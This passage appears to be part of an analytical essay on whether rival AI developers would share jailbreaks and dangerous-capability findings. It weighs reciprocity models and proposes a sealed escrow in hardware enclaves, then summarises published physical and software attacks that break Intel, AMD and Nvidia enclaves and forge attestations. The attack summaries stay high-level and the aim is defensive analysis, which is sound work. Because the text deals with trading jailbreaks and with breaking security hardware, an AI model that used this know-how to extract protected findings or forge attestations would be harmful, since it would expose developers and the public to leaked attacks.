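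Across 3,118 decisions, the initial gap had no detectable effect on whether a conversation continued once it had begun. The result held when Ganglmair and Holcomb adjusted for each student's general willingness to share. This adjustment matters because if only generous students open a conversation when they have a lot to lose, their generosity could also keep it going and hide an effect of the gap.

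The drop from 94.7% to 64.4% is less certain than it looks. Each treatment had only one session, with two separate groups of students, and the most cautious statistical test gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The results may have depended a good deal on which students turned up. Three of the treatments had a gap of one idea, so the model implies the same rate of starting in all three, but the rates were 80%, 89% and 95%. The drop is measured from the highest of these, so the true effect could well be smaller than 30 points, though it is probably not zero.

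The model also implies that nobody with a lead of three should start sharing, but nearly two-thirds did. The lead mainly deterred students who were reluctant to share in general, of whom only 37% started, against about 90% of the others. Partners were no more likely to reply when the leader had given up a large advantage, though they replied more often when the leader had begun with more ideas. An AI developer that gives up a big lead by sharing therefore can't count on that sacrifice to make its rival more likely to share in return.

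An experiment with students and imaginary investment ideas can test whether people respond to these incentives in isolation, which field data can't easily do. But it can't reveal the values of p, β and θ for real developers, and whether the model predicts sharing depends on those values. The students also knew exactly who was ahead and by how much. Their ideas were always harmless, whereas a leaked jailbreak can do harm, and they never met the same partner again. AI developers deal with each other for years, which should make them more willing to share, but they have far more at stake than the students' twenty dollars, which may make them less willing. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the results but not the percentages.

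### Steel mills that helped their rivals

Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, described interviews with managers at eleven American steel minimill firms, which make steel by melting scrap. He chose the four largest firms, six others at random, and Quanex, which the industry regarded as an exception. Managers at every firm except Quanex said their staff routinely traded production know-how with other mills, in some cases with direct competitors. Some firms had trained a rival's workers for free or sent people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

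The firms didn't keep a tally of what they shared, but they expected something in return. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much they told another mill "depends on what the other guy knows". Firms offered valuable know-how only to those that could offer similarly valuable know-how in return, much as the leading firm in Stein's model doesn't share ideas with a firm that is far behind. Quanex said it didn't trade because it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel had to rely on the firms' own descriptions of how they behaved, but their separate accounts were detailed and very similar.

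He explained the trading with a simple calculation. Suppose two mills have each worked out one trick. A trick is worth 10 to a mill if both mills know it, and 14 if only that mill does. If they swap, each has two shared tricks worth 20. If both keep quiet, each has one exclusive trick worth 14. A mill that learns the other's trick without sharing its own gets 24 and leaves the other with 10. Each mill is therefore tempted to cheat in any single trade, but both do better over many trades by swapping, so the threat of being cut off can deter cheating.

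If exclusive possession adds 12 instead of 4, swapping still gives each mill 20, but staying silent gives each 22. They would no longer want to swap even if both were trustworthy. In general, if R is what a piece of know-how earns a firm when both have it, and ΔR is the extra it earns from having it alone, swapping is worthwhile only when R > ΔR.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they shared freely with rivals until a competition for an important government contract came near, then stopped until somebody had won it. Delay does more harm just before a contest, so ΔR rises temporarily. AI developers might likewise stop sharing in the weeks before they launch a model.

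Unlike Stein, von Hippel didn't need to assume that one firm's ideas build on another's, because in his account each side can more easily see what the other is doing. A steel engineer with a problem phones someone at another mill and asks for help. He can tell if the other engineer refuses, and he discovers bad advice as soon as he tries it. In Stein's conversation, a firm that says nothing may be withholding an idea or may not have one to share.

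Among AI developers, the threat of being cut off from future sharing deters fake findings better than it deters withholding. A recipient can test a jailbreak within minutes, so a developer that sent fakes would soon be caught. But a developer can't ask a rival about a jailbreak it has never heard of, and if the rival sends nothing for a month, it can't tell whether the rival's testers found nothing or its managers are holding something back.

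Trading was cheap for the steel engineers because they decided what to share themselves, without lawyers. Von Hippel thought this suited small pieces of know-how, and experts in the oil and chemical industries told him that those industries might use formal licences because their know-how was so valuable. Few people would also want individual engineers to decide over the telephone who should hear about a way to bring out a dangerous ability. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton from a shape that no other minimill could roll, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting. The sales department was furious, but the disclosure did not endanger the public, as sharing a dangerous-capability finding could.

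He did mention that competitors may all gain from spreading information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry. He gave no data for this example, but it is the closest thing in his chapter to an AI safety finding.

### Free-riding and competition in computer security

From the late 1990s, the US government encouraged industries to set up centres where companies could share information about cyberattacks. Economists who studied these centres reached conclusions that differ from Stein's in two opposite ways.

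*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and what portion of the results to share. In the simplest version of the model, what a firm learns from its partner replaces work it would have done itself. Suppose each firm alone would spend 100. If both share half of what they learn, each can spend about 67, get the other 33 from its partner, and be exactly as secure as before.

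But suppose one firm stops sharing. Its partner now gets no help and goes back to spending 100, half of which still benefits the firm that stopped, so that firm can cut its own spending from 67 to 50. The partner has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, both spend 100 again. Gordon and colleagues proved more generally that when firms are free to choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is to share nothing.

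This result doesn't depend on competition. The model deliberately leaves out any profit a firm might make when its rival suffers a breach. In Stein's model, firms that don't compete at all (θ = 0) always have an incentive to share if they expect a reply, whereas here they never share. Stein's recipient builds on the information and sends back something new, so telling it more brings more in return. But here the recipient uses the information to save itself work, so the more it is told, the less it has to share later.

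A developer that regularly received good jailbreaks from a rival might well employ fewer testers, so the free-riding model probably describes routine jailbreaks better than misuse reports, where each side sees a different part of the same abuse. But the model covers only one round of decisions. Firms that met every year could threaten to stop sharing, as the steel mills did, if they could see how much their rivals were withholding.

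Gordon and colleagues proposed that a sharing organisation should charge each member for the losses that the others suffer, and pay each a fixed subsidy so that nobody loses money overall when all behave well. Each member would then want to prevent the others' losses as much as its own. This would be hard to arrange for AI developers, because the victims of misuse are often members of the public, whose losses don't appear in any developer's accounts.

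Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, disagree with Stein about how competition affects sharing. In their model, firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, provided that one firm's spending on security doesn't take too many customers from the other. When a firm shares security information, customers have more confidence in its rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which lets the firm that shared raise its own price without losing many customers. The closer the two products are, the more each firm gains when the other raises its price. The model implies that firms whose products don't compete at all would share nothing, because they would risk a leak and gain nothing in return.

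Stein's firms can't benefit in this way. When two of them have equal costs, they compete away all their profit on contested customers, so helping the rival can only hurt a firm there. The two models make different assumptions about demand, and each could be right about a different market. If a scandal involving one chatbot frightens businesses away from chatbots altogether, every developer gains by helping the others avoid scandals, and close competitors may gain most. If those businesses simply switch to another chatbot, a developer profits from its rival's trouble and Stein's model fits better. Gal-Or and Ghose acknowledged that if sharing reduces demand for the rival's product instead of raising it, no firm in their model shares. They had no data on which case is more common, and neither model has been tested on AI companies.

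Stein's assumptions seem closer to the truth for methods that also make a model more capable, since the recipient gets a better product as well as a safer one.

### Where reciprocity runs out

Developers can probably get much of the benefit of an escrow from repeated exchange if they are roughly evenly matched, expect to deal with each other for years, and mostly trade jailbreaks and misuse reports. Each finding is fairly small, so a developer that gets nothing back loses little and can stop sharing. Firms would still free-ride by looking for too few findings or passing on too few, but a safer way to hand over findings wouldn't fix that.

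Reciprocity is much less likely to work when one developer is far ahead of the other. The one behind has little to offer, and both the theory and the experiment suggest that the leader often won't share first. Ganglmair and Holcomb recommend pilot projects and disclosure in stages, though they didn't test either. These might help with a collection of jailbreaks, since the leader could send one and wait for a reply. They would help less with a single method for bringing out a dangerous ability, which may be hard to divide. A developer that is otherwise level with its rivals may also withhold such a method, because one exceptional finding can be worth as much as a lead of several ordinary ones.

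Payment could solve some of these cases. In the earlier example, with half the customers contested and a lead of three ideas, the leader earned 49 by keeping quiet and 41 by disclosing. Disclosure would raise the other firm's earnings from nothing to 41, so it could pay the leader 20 and both would be better off. But any such payment runs into Arrow's problem, which an escrow could help with and reciprocity can't.

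But it couldn't make every pair of firms willing to share. With the same lead of three ideas, if θ is above about 0.7, the two firms together earn less after sharing than the leader earned alone, because competition passes the benefit on to their customers in lower prices. No payment between the firms could then make both willing, however safely they could exchange the information. The same is true of von Hippel's mills when a trick is worth more as one mill's secret than as something both know.

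## How a sealed escrow would work

Some pairs of developers would both gain from the sale of a finding, but they need a way to prevent the buyer from taking the finding without paying. A sealed escrow, a program in protected hardware, would provide one. It would receive the finding, let the buyer's software agent inspect it, and then release or delete it under rules both sides set in advance.

### Why two developers need a third party

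Suppose two developers have each found a jailbreak for the other's model and agree to swap them. Whoever sends first may get nothing back. Taking turns sending one line at a time doesn't solve this, because one developer will have a usable copy before the other does and can then stop sending.

In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set out three requirements for a fair method. If both sides are honest and both items match their descriptions, each side gets what it wanted. For an honest side, the exchange always ends in either success or cancellation. If anyone cheats, no honest side loses anything valuable.

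Two parties who distrust each other can't get all of this just by exchanging messages, whatever procedure they use. A theorem in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) helps show why. It concerns two computers that try to agree on a random bit, a 0 or a 1, by sending each other messages. At every stage, each computer has a fallback, the bit it would settle on if the other stopped responding. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message but usually match by the end, so at some point one computer gets a hint of the result before the other does. A cheater can quit at that point if the hint is unfavorable.

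Cleve also showed that if the two computers normally agree with probability ½ + ε and exchange r rounds of messages, some cheat can push the other computer's result away from 50:50 by at least ε / (4r + 1). When they always agree, ε is ½, so a cheat can shift the odds by at least 1.2 percentage points in a ten-round procedure. Adding rounds lowers this minimum, to about 0.01 points with a thousand rounds, but never to zero.

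A perfectly fair exchange would let two computers run a perfect coin toss. Each would pick a random bit, they would swap bits fairly, and the result would be 0 if the bits matched and 1 if they didn't. Neither computer could look at the other's bit and then back out, and if the swap failed, an honest computer would use a random bit as its result. Cleve proved that such a coin toss is impossible, so two parties can't make a perfectly fair exchange on their own. Pagnia and Gärtner argued for this impossibility directly in 1999. A later paper, *On solving fair exchange and related distributed problems in Byzantine environments*, showed that any solution needs a participant that all the others trust in advance.

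The usual remedy is a trustee that receives both sides' items and forwards them only after checking that each is what the other side asked for. In a protocol that Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed for swapping digital signatures, the third party steps in only if one side cheats or crashes. This works for signatures because each side knows beforehand exactly what it should receive. The buyer of a jailbreak doesn't know that beforehand, so a trustee would have to examine every jailbreak.

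A trustee that examines the finding for the buyer also deals with Arrow's valuation problem. But a human trustee can't forget the finding after reading it. Both developers would have to trust that person not to leak it, sell it or take it to a new job for as long as it had value. A program can erase its copy, but the developers would need to know which program is running and that nobody can read its memory.

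### Enclaves and remote attestation

Whoever runs an ordinary computer can read everything on it, including data that belongs to other people. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave keeps in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the operating system, the owner and any cloud company renting out the machine can read only the encrypted version.

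The developers also need to know that the enclave is running the escrow program and not an altered copy. They can check this with remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the program an enclave is running. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which a language model inside an enclave checks private data for two parties who distrust each other, and explains how attestation works. When a program loads, the chip measures it by computing a short fingerprint from the code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint. The chip then signs the fingerprint, and outsiders can check the signature.

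Two developers could use attestation like this:

1. Both read the escrow program's source code and compute its fingerprint for themselves.
2. The program starts in the enclave and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key.
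4. Each developer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its own, and then sends its material encrypted with the public key.

The machine's owner can copy this material but can't read it. The program deletes it by destroying the private key, which makes any copies the owner kept useless. *Auditor in a box* also proposes a scheme for monitoring customers' conversations. The enclave in that scheme has to read stored records later, so it saves its key in a form that the same program can recover after a restart. An escrow shouldn't save its key this way, because the owner could then restart the program and run an old finding through it again.

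Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program handles the findings as agreed. A program that e-mailed every finding to the recipient would still pass, so someone on each side has to read the code. The developers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since anyone who controlled the signing keys could forge an attestation for an enclave that didn't exist. And they have to trust the hardware to keep the enclave's contents secret, although researchers have broken into enclaves several times.

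The machine's owner can't read the finding but can still disconnect the machine. In *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules*, Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues gave each party a tamper-proof module that always follows its instructions. They proved that even then, no algorithm can guarantee a fair exchange if half the parties are dishonest, which in a two-party exchange means a single cheat. The modules can communicate only through the parties' own computers, so a cheat can let the other side's item in while blocking its own from going out.

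Avoine and colleagues found a partial remedy. The modules first exchange a random number of dummy messages, and they cancel everything if one goes missing. A cheat doesn't know when the real decision is being made, so an attempt to cheat will probably come too early and achieve nothing. The parties can make the chance of successful cheating as small as they like, but making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds on average.

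It would be simpler to run one enclave on a machine that neither developer controls. Cloud companies are the obvious hosts, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves. If one of them is involved in a sale, the enclave should run on someone else's machine.

### The game without protection

Stephenson and colleagues designed their escrow for an inventor (the seller) who needs an investor (the buyer). The invention is worth ω, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and is known only to the seller. The buyer could help realise this full value. If they make no deal, the seller gets α₀ω, where α₀ is above 0 and at most 1, and the buyer gets nothing. These amounts are their outside options.

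The seller can disclose all of the invention, none of it, or some part worth d. The buyer won't invest without seeing something. After seeing it, the buyer can either pay a price P or take what it has seen for nothing:

| The buyer's choice | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pays P | P + α₀(ω − d) | d − P |
| Takes it | α₀(ω − d) | d |

The buyer always does better by taking it, because it avoids paying the price. The seller can foresee this, so it expects a payoff of α₀(ω − d), which is highest when d is zero. Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 and α₀ is 0.5. The seller gets 0.4 by disclosing nothing, 0.2 by disclosing half and nothing by disclosing everything. It therefore discloses nothing, and half of the invention's value is wasted.

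This game is harsher on the seller than Anton and Yao's 1994 model, in which the seller could threaten to tell a competitor about the invention if the buyer took it. This game has only one buyer, so the seller has no such threat. The game also assumes that whatever the buyer takes is then worth nothing to the seller. That is too pessimistic for a jailbreak, since the discloser still has its own repaired model.

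### Five steps and a theorem

The escrow changes the order of events:

1. The seller learns the value of its invention.
2. Each side decides whether to hand the negotiation to a software agent in the enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the game without protection.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
4. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price. Each agent then chooses to accept or exit.
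5. If both accept, the invention goes to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) reduces the enclave's rule to a few lines of code, which return the contract if there is a deal and nothing if there isn't. If two agents negotiated on an ordinary server that kept a log, both sides could read everything afterwards, even if the talks had failed. With the enclave, the buyer's agent knows the whole invention during step 4 but can't take it out of the enclave, and loses it if it doesn't pay.

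To predict the price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in which two parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains. If the seller discloses everything, its gain over its outside option is P − α₀ω, and the buyer's gain is ω − P. The product is

(P − α₀ω)(ω − P).

This is zero when P equals α₀ω and again when P equals ω, and it peaks halfway between them, at P = ½(1 + α₀)ω. So the seller's share of the value is

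s = (1 + α₀) / 2.

In the example, s is 0.75 and the price is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The seller's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the buyer's from 0 to 0.2, so each gains 0.2, and none of the invention's value is lost. A seller with a better outside option gets a higher price but gains less from the deal. If α₀ were 0.9, the price would be 0.76, only 0.04 more than the 0.72 the seller could make alone.

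With the escrow, the seller has a reason to disclose everything. If it disclosed only a part worth d, it would earn sd from the sale and α₀(ω − d) from the rest, for a total of α₀ω + ½(1 − α₀)d. In the example this is 0.4 + 0.25d, so the seller earns more as it discloses more, whereas without the escrow it earned less.

If the agents do exactly what their owners want, and the invention's value is below the ceiling that the hardware can protect, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure at a price of sω (Theorem 1 in the paper). Both sides strictly prefer this to the outcome without an enclave, in which the seller gets α₀ω and the buyer gets nothing.

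The theorem needs two small corrections. The preference is strict only if α₀ is less than 1, because a seller that can get the full value alone gains nothing from a deal. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by opting in if it expects the other to refuse in step 2. This is less worrying than the mutual silence in Stein's model of conversation, because a firm that opts in alone loses nothing.

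An escrow would also help with the problem Arrow raised about averages. In the earlier example, nine out of ten tips were worthless and the tenth was worth 100, so a buyer who couldn't inspect them offered 10 for any tip. With an escrow and an α₀ of 0.5, the good tip would sell for 75 and the others for nothing. People with worthless tips would have no reason to offer them, and the low average price would no longer deter the person with the good one.

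The buyer must set the budget before anyone on its side has seen the invention. A budget of s is enough, because no invention is worth more than 1. This budget also limits how much the agent can overpay by mistake. But a buyer might set a lower budget as a bargaining tactic. If its agent has only 0.45 to spend in the example, the seller would rather accept 0.45 than exit with 0.4.

The seller can counter this tactic if the invention divides into parts. It can disclose a part worth 0.6 at the normal price of 0.45 and keep the rest, which it can use alone to earn another 0.1. The seller then has 0.55 and the buyer only 0.15, so the tactic leaves the buyer 0.05 worse off. A jailbreak may not divide so neatly, but the discloser could instead insist on seeing the recipient's budget first, as Stephenson and colleagues also suggest.

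They call the arrangement an "ironclad NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). An ordinary NDA helps only after somebody has misused the information, whereas the enclave prevents misuse during the talks and leaves nothing to misuse if they fail.

### Forgetting on condition

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) treat the escrow as one use of a more general ability to forget chosen information in view of others. Game theory usually assumes perfect recall, which means that players remember everything they have done and learned. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. A player who takes it permanently loses the ability to tell apart some situations that memory would have kept distinct. The player remembers taking the pill, and everyone else sees it happen, which is essential because secret forgetting wouldn't reassure the other players. With an enclave, attestation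 shows the other side that the program will delete what it has learned.

Their example of Arrow's paradox is an American spy who wants to sell the KGB a list of agents' names. The KGB pays first, through an intermediary, and holds the spy while it checks the names. If it likes the list, the spy keeps the money and leaves. If it doesn't, the spy returns the money and goes free only after the KGB's officers have taken the pill.

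The KGB can also insist that the spy take the pill after a sale, so that he can't sell the list to anyone else. This prevents resale, the other obstacle Arrow described, which Stephenson and colleagues' protocol doesn't address. This requirement wouldn't suit AI developers, because a discloser has to remember its jailbreak to keep its own model safe, and the public is better off if the discloser also warns other developers.

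Forgetting can also encourage honest bidding. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days and knows only that the most the customer would pay is somewhere between 0 and 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a customer who buys then will face a higher price on the second. Many customers therefore hold back, and the shopkeeper makes an average total of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 each day and makes an average total of 0.5.

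A developer that buys findings has the same reason to hold back, because a high bid for one jailbreak suggests it would pay a lot for the next. The bid may also reveal that the developer's model has no defence against that kind of attack. If the enclave deletes the bids along with the finding, failed talks reveal very little. Successful talks reveal the price, so the buyer would still have some reason to hold back.

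People can't take such a pill, so the developers would have to leave the inspection to software. A copy of a language model can read a jailbreak, judge it and then be deleted along with everything it has read. But no human expert on the recipient's side could look at the finding before the deal, so the agent couldn't consult one if it was unsure about something.

### Two AI developers

No one seems to have published a proposal for AI developers to trade findings this way. Stephenson and colleagues wrote about inventors and investors, so using their design between AI developers is an extension that their theorem doesn't automatically cover. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed using enclaves to prove and sell knowledge. *Auditor in a box* mentions that one AI laboratory might want to verify that another isn't training models, though that would be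 an inspection rather than a trade.

Suppose developer A has found a universal jailbreak that works on developer B's model. They agree on an escrow program and check its attestation. A loads the jailbreak, and B loads a budget, a copy of its model and a list of the jailbreaks it already knows about. Inside the enclave, B's agent tries the jailbreak on the copy, counts how often it works and checks whether it is on the list. A's agent and B's agent then bargain. If both accept, B receives the jailbreak and A receives the money. If either exits, the enclave deletes the jailbreak, the list, the copy of the model and the bids.

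This would solve two problems with partial disclosure. B's model would handle every attempt, but B would keep no records in which it could find the technique. B's agent could also check whether the jailbreak is new without either company seeing the other's material.

The technology for running a large model this way already exists. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, in which an outside evaluator tests a Gemini model inside an enclave. The evaluator can't see the model's weights (the numbers that define it), and Google can't see the test questions. The protection seems to slow models only slightly. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which it slowed language models by no more than 7%.

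In the earlier made-up example, the jailbreak was worth 5 to the recipient and disclosing it cost the discloser 3, so the two agents would settle on a price of 4. The escrow could also get a clear leader to share. In the example from Stein's model, sharing three ideas cost the leader 8 and earned its rival 41, so the rival would pay about 24 if they split the gain equally.

An escrow still can't help when competition is so fierce that a finding is worth more to one firm as a secret than to both firms together if shared. The agents would exit, and the enclave would delete the finding. Stephenson and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that α₀ is no greater than 1. That assumption is reasonable for an inventor who needs an investor's money, but it may not hold between rivals.

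B could also offer a finding of its own in exchange. Each side loads its finding into the enclave, both agents inspect both findings, and the enclave releases both or neither. This avoids the awkwardness of pricing a jailbreak, but the two findings may not be equally valuable. Suppose A's finding is worth 5 to B and A loses 3 by disclosing it, while B's finding is worth 2 to A and B loses 1 by disclosing it. In a straight swap, B gains 4 but A loses 1, so A would refuse. If B added a payment of 2.5, each would gain 1.5. B could instead promise A another finding next year, but the enclave can't hold a finding nobody has made yet. A would have to trust B to keep its promise, as the steel mills trusted each other.

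The inspection could leak the finding. Pagnia and colleagues pointed out that if each side writes the routine that checks the other's item, a cheat can write one that sends them the item and then reports that the check failed. B's agent is also a routine that one side writes to check the other's item, so the enclave has to block all outgoing messages except the final decision during the inspection. *Auditor in a box* suggests a simple filter that lets only a single yes or no out of the enclave, however the language model inside behaves.

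Even a single yes or no can reveal information. In the earlier example, a model passed a training exercise for network defenders once it could take notes between steps. If B suspected that A's dangerous-capability finding was similar, it could tell its agent to exit if the method involved note-taking and to bargain normally otherwise. B would then learn most of what it wanted to know from a quick exit, without paying. Longer and more complicated findings are safer, because B would learn only one small fact from each failed session and A could refuse to hold another.

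A could ask to read B's instructions to its agent before the session, but that would make it easier for A to cheat B. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a text containing certain keywords. A seller who has read the checking routine can string the keywords together and sell a worthless text that passes the check. Similarly, if A knew which 50 requests B's agent would use to test a jailbreak, it could prepare one that worked on those 50 and little else. To prevent this, the two developers could agree on the testing method but have the enclave select the requests at random from a large collection. They could start with the Frontier Model Forum's existing framework for rating jailbreaks.

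All of these protections end at release, when the finding leaves the enclave and B's staff can read it. B can then copy the finding, pass it on or use it for any purpose, and the enclave can't prevent or detect this. In Stephenson and colleagues' model this doesn't matter, because the buyer has paid for the invention and the seller no longer cares what happens to it. But A does care if B could use a method for eliciting a dangerous ability to improve its own product, or if a careless employee at B might leak the method. A could charge more to cover its own expected losses, but that money wouldn't protect the people whom a leak would harm.

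## Whether the hardware and the agents can be trusted

The theorem behind the escrow assumes that nobody can break into the enclave and that the agents do exactly what their owners want. Since September 2025, researchers have got past the protections of enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and language models make mistakes. An imperfect escrow could still be good enough for some findings, depending on how it fails and how much a thief would gain.

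### What "tamper-proof" promises

Nobody can open a tamper-proof box without permission. A tamper-resistant box takes a thief time, skill or money to open. A tamper-evident box may be easy to open, but its owner can see afterwards that somebody did, as with the foil seal on a jar of coffee. A safe may be tamper-resistant without being tamper-evident, if a skilled thief can open it and lock it again.

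For an escrow, detecting tampering is worth much less than preventing it, because nobody can take back a jailbreak that a thief has read. Evidence of tampering helps mainly by deterring hosts who expect to be caught.

Stephenson and colleagues refer to "tamper-proof programs" in their abstract, but in their section on security they claim only that enclaves often have "tamper-evident properties", and they concede that hackers sometimes break into them. Their theorem requires the programs to be tamper-proof, while their estimate of how valuable a secret the hardware can protect relies on tamper evidence. They give Intel's SGX as an example of a real enclave. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) includes the standard warning that no product "can be absolutely secure".

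### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Intel sells two kinds of enclave, SGX and the newer TDX, and is phasing out SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for its AI chips. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use a cheap home-made device attached to a server.

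The Belgian university KU Leuven announced the first attack, Battering RAM. An engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves, described WireTap in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarised TEE.fail in a conference poster, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) presented the newest attack in *DDRop*.

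| Attack | Published | Enclaves affected | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Data inside the enclave |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign Intel attestations, and private keys inside enclaves |
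| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, data inside the enclave and a way to forge attestations |

The first two attacks work only on servers with an older type of memory, but the other two work on current servers. An attacker needs only a short time with the machine. WireTap took less than 45 minutes. For TEE.fail, the Ritual engineer says about 15 minutes, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says three. The attacker generally also needs control of the server's operating system, which the host of an escrow would already have.

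A host that could read the enclave's memory could read the finding. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the DDRop attack can read enclave memory only in TDX's default mode, but its forged attestation also works in a stricter optional mode.

Forgery is the more worrying result because the forger may not need access to the escrow machine. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign an attestation for any computer, including one with no enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running programs without any protection. A rival could therefore buy a server, break into it in its own laboratory, and use the stolen key to pose as the escrow. The discloser would check the signature, find nothing wrong, and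 send its jailbreak to the rival, even if the real escrow machine were well guarded.

An attacker with physical access can tamper with current enclaves, and the tampering can be hard to detect afterwards. KU Leuven reported that an attacker could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The DDRop team copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, and the machine kept running with its attestation unchanged.

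Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it never promised protection against them. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan a fix either. It had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice that credits several KU Leuven researchers. According to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different physical attack that it also considers out of scope. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing chips with an update, so machines with those chips will remain vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

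The chipmakers' position makes sense for a hospital that rents space from a large cloud company and trusts its guards, but less sense for an escrow, which is supposed to work even if nobody trusts the host.

### Attacks by software alone

A host may not even need to touch the machine. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran language models inside Intel TDX and recovered users' prompts from outside, without breaking the encryption, by observing how the protected program used the processor. Extra protection on the AI chip would not have helped, because the leak occurs before the model starts to work on the text.

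Something close to this would happen in an escrow, where the recipient's agent is a language model that has to read the text of the jailbreak. A host that used this attack might be able to read the jailbreak too. The researchers notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other firms in November 2025. They also wrote a replacement for the leaking part of the program, and it slows the model only modestly. Intel likewise replied, in its notice *TDXRay* (2026), that programmers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance. So the developers could prevent these leaks, but they would have to review the escrow's code for them as well as check that the program follows the agreed rules.

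AMD's enclaves have had more serious problems. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Fabricked that gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack works every time and requires only software. In September the same project published *Mior* (2026), which describes a different way to exploit the same part of the chip to read protected memory and forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes a third attack, in which a host extracts data from AMD enclaves while the processor is handling it.

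Manufacturers can usually patch flaws like these, unlike the physical ones. But a patch can't undo a leak from an earlier session, and the developers can't know which flaws researchers will publish next year. An escrow that runs for an hour and then deletes everything is safer in this respect than a server that holds secrets for years, because an attacker has to know about the flaw before the session starts.

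### Who would host the escrow

An ordinary thief couldn't easily carry out the physical attacks. The Ritual engineer points out that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's are comparable. But these companies develop AI models themselves, and their security wouldn't keep them out of their own data centres. Google also has the necessary skills in-house, since one of its researchers co-wrote both the DDRop paper and the paper on the attack that recovered prompts.

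If the two developers chose a host they trusted, they would still have to make sure that their findings went to that host's machines. Attestation identifies the program a machine is running, but not where the machine is. According to the Ritual engineer, an attestation from one of Google's TDX machines looks exactly like one from a machine in somebody's basement running the same software. Microsoft's cloud adds a signature to show that the machine belongs to Microsoft. Amazon's Nitro system also signs for its machines, but it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

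The connection to the machine can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which showed that an attacker can divert a connection from a sound server to a compromised one without the customer noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

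Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular chips known to be in a safe place. This is awkward for a network that anyone can join, but it suits an escrow between two developers. They could agree on one processor, record its identity, and reject attestations from any other. A key stolen from a server in a rival's laboratory would then be useless. Intel has also published a standard way for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular chip, though the Ritual engineer wrote that the tools for it hadn't yet been released.

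The two developers could go further and buy a new server together, keep it in a neutral building, and have staff from both firms watch it until the session ends. Neither could then attach a device without the other seeing. Somebody could still tamper with the server before delivery, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list as one way to carry out their attack. The developers could reduce that risk by choosing the server at random from several shops' stock.

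But the more closely people guard the machine, the less the enclave adds. If both firms trust the watchers and can inspect the software, an ordinary computer with no network connection would do much the same job, and they could destroy it afterwards. The enclave would still make it easier to confirm which program was running and provide a second barrier if a watcher was careless. With people guarding the machine, though, the arrangement would no longer be a cheap service that two rivals could use at short notice.

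Governments can also order a host to cooperate and to keep quiet about it. This may not matter much to two American firms that already brief their government on sensitive discoveries, but it would matter a great deal to firms in different countries. DeepSeek is unlikely to load a finding onto a server in Virginia, as is OpenAI to use one in Hangzhou.

### How valuable a finding the escrow can protect

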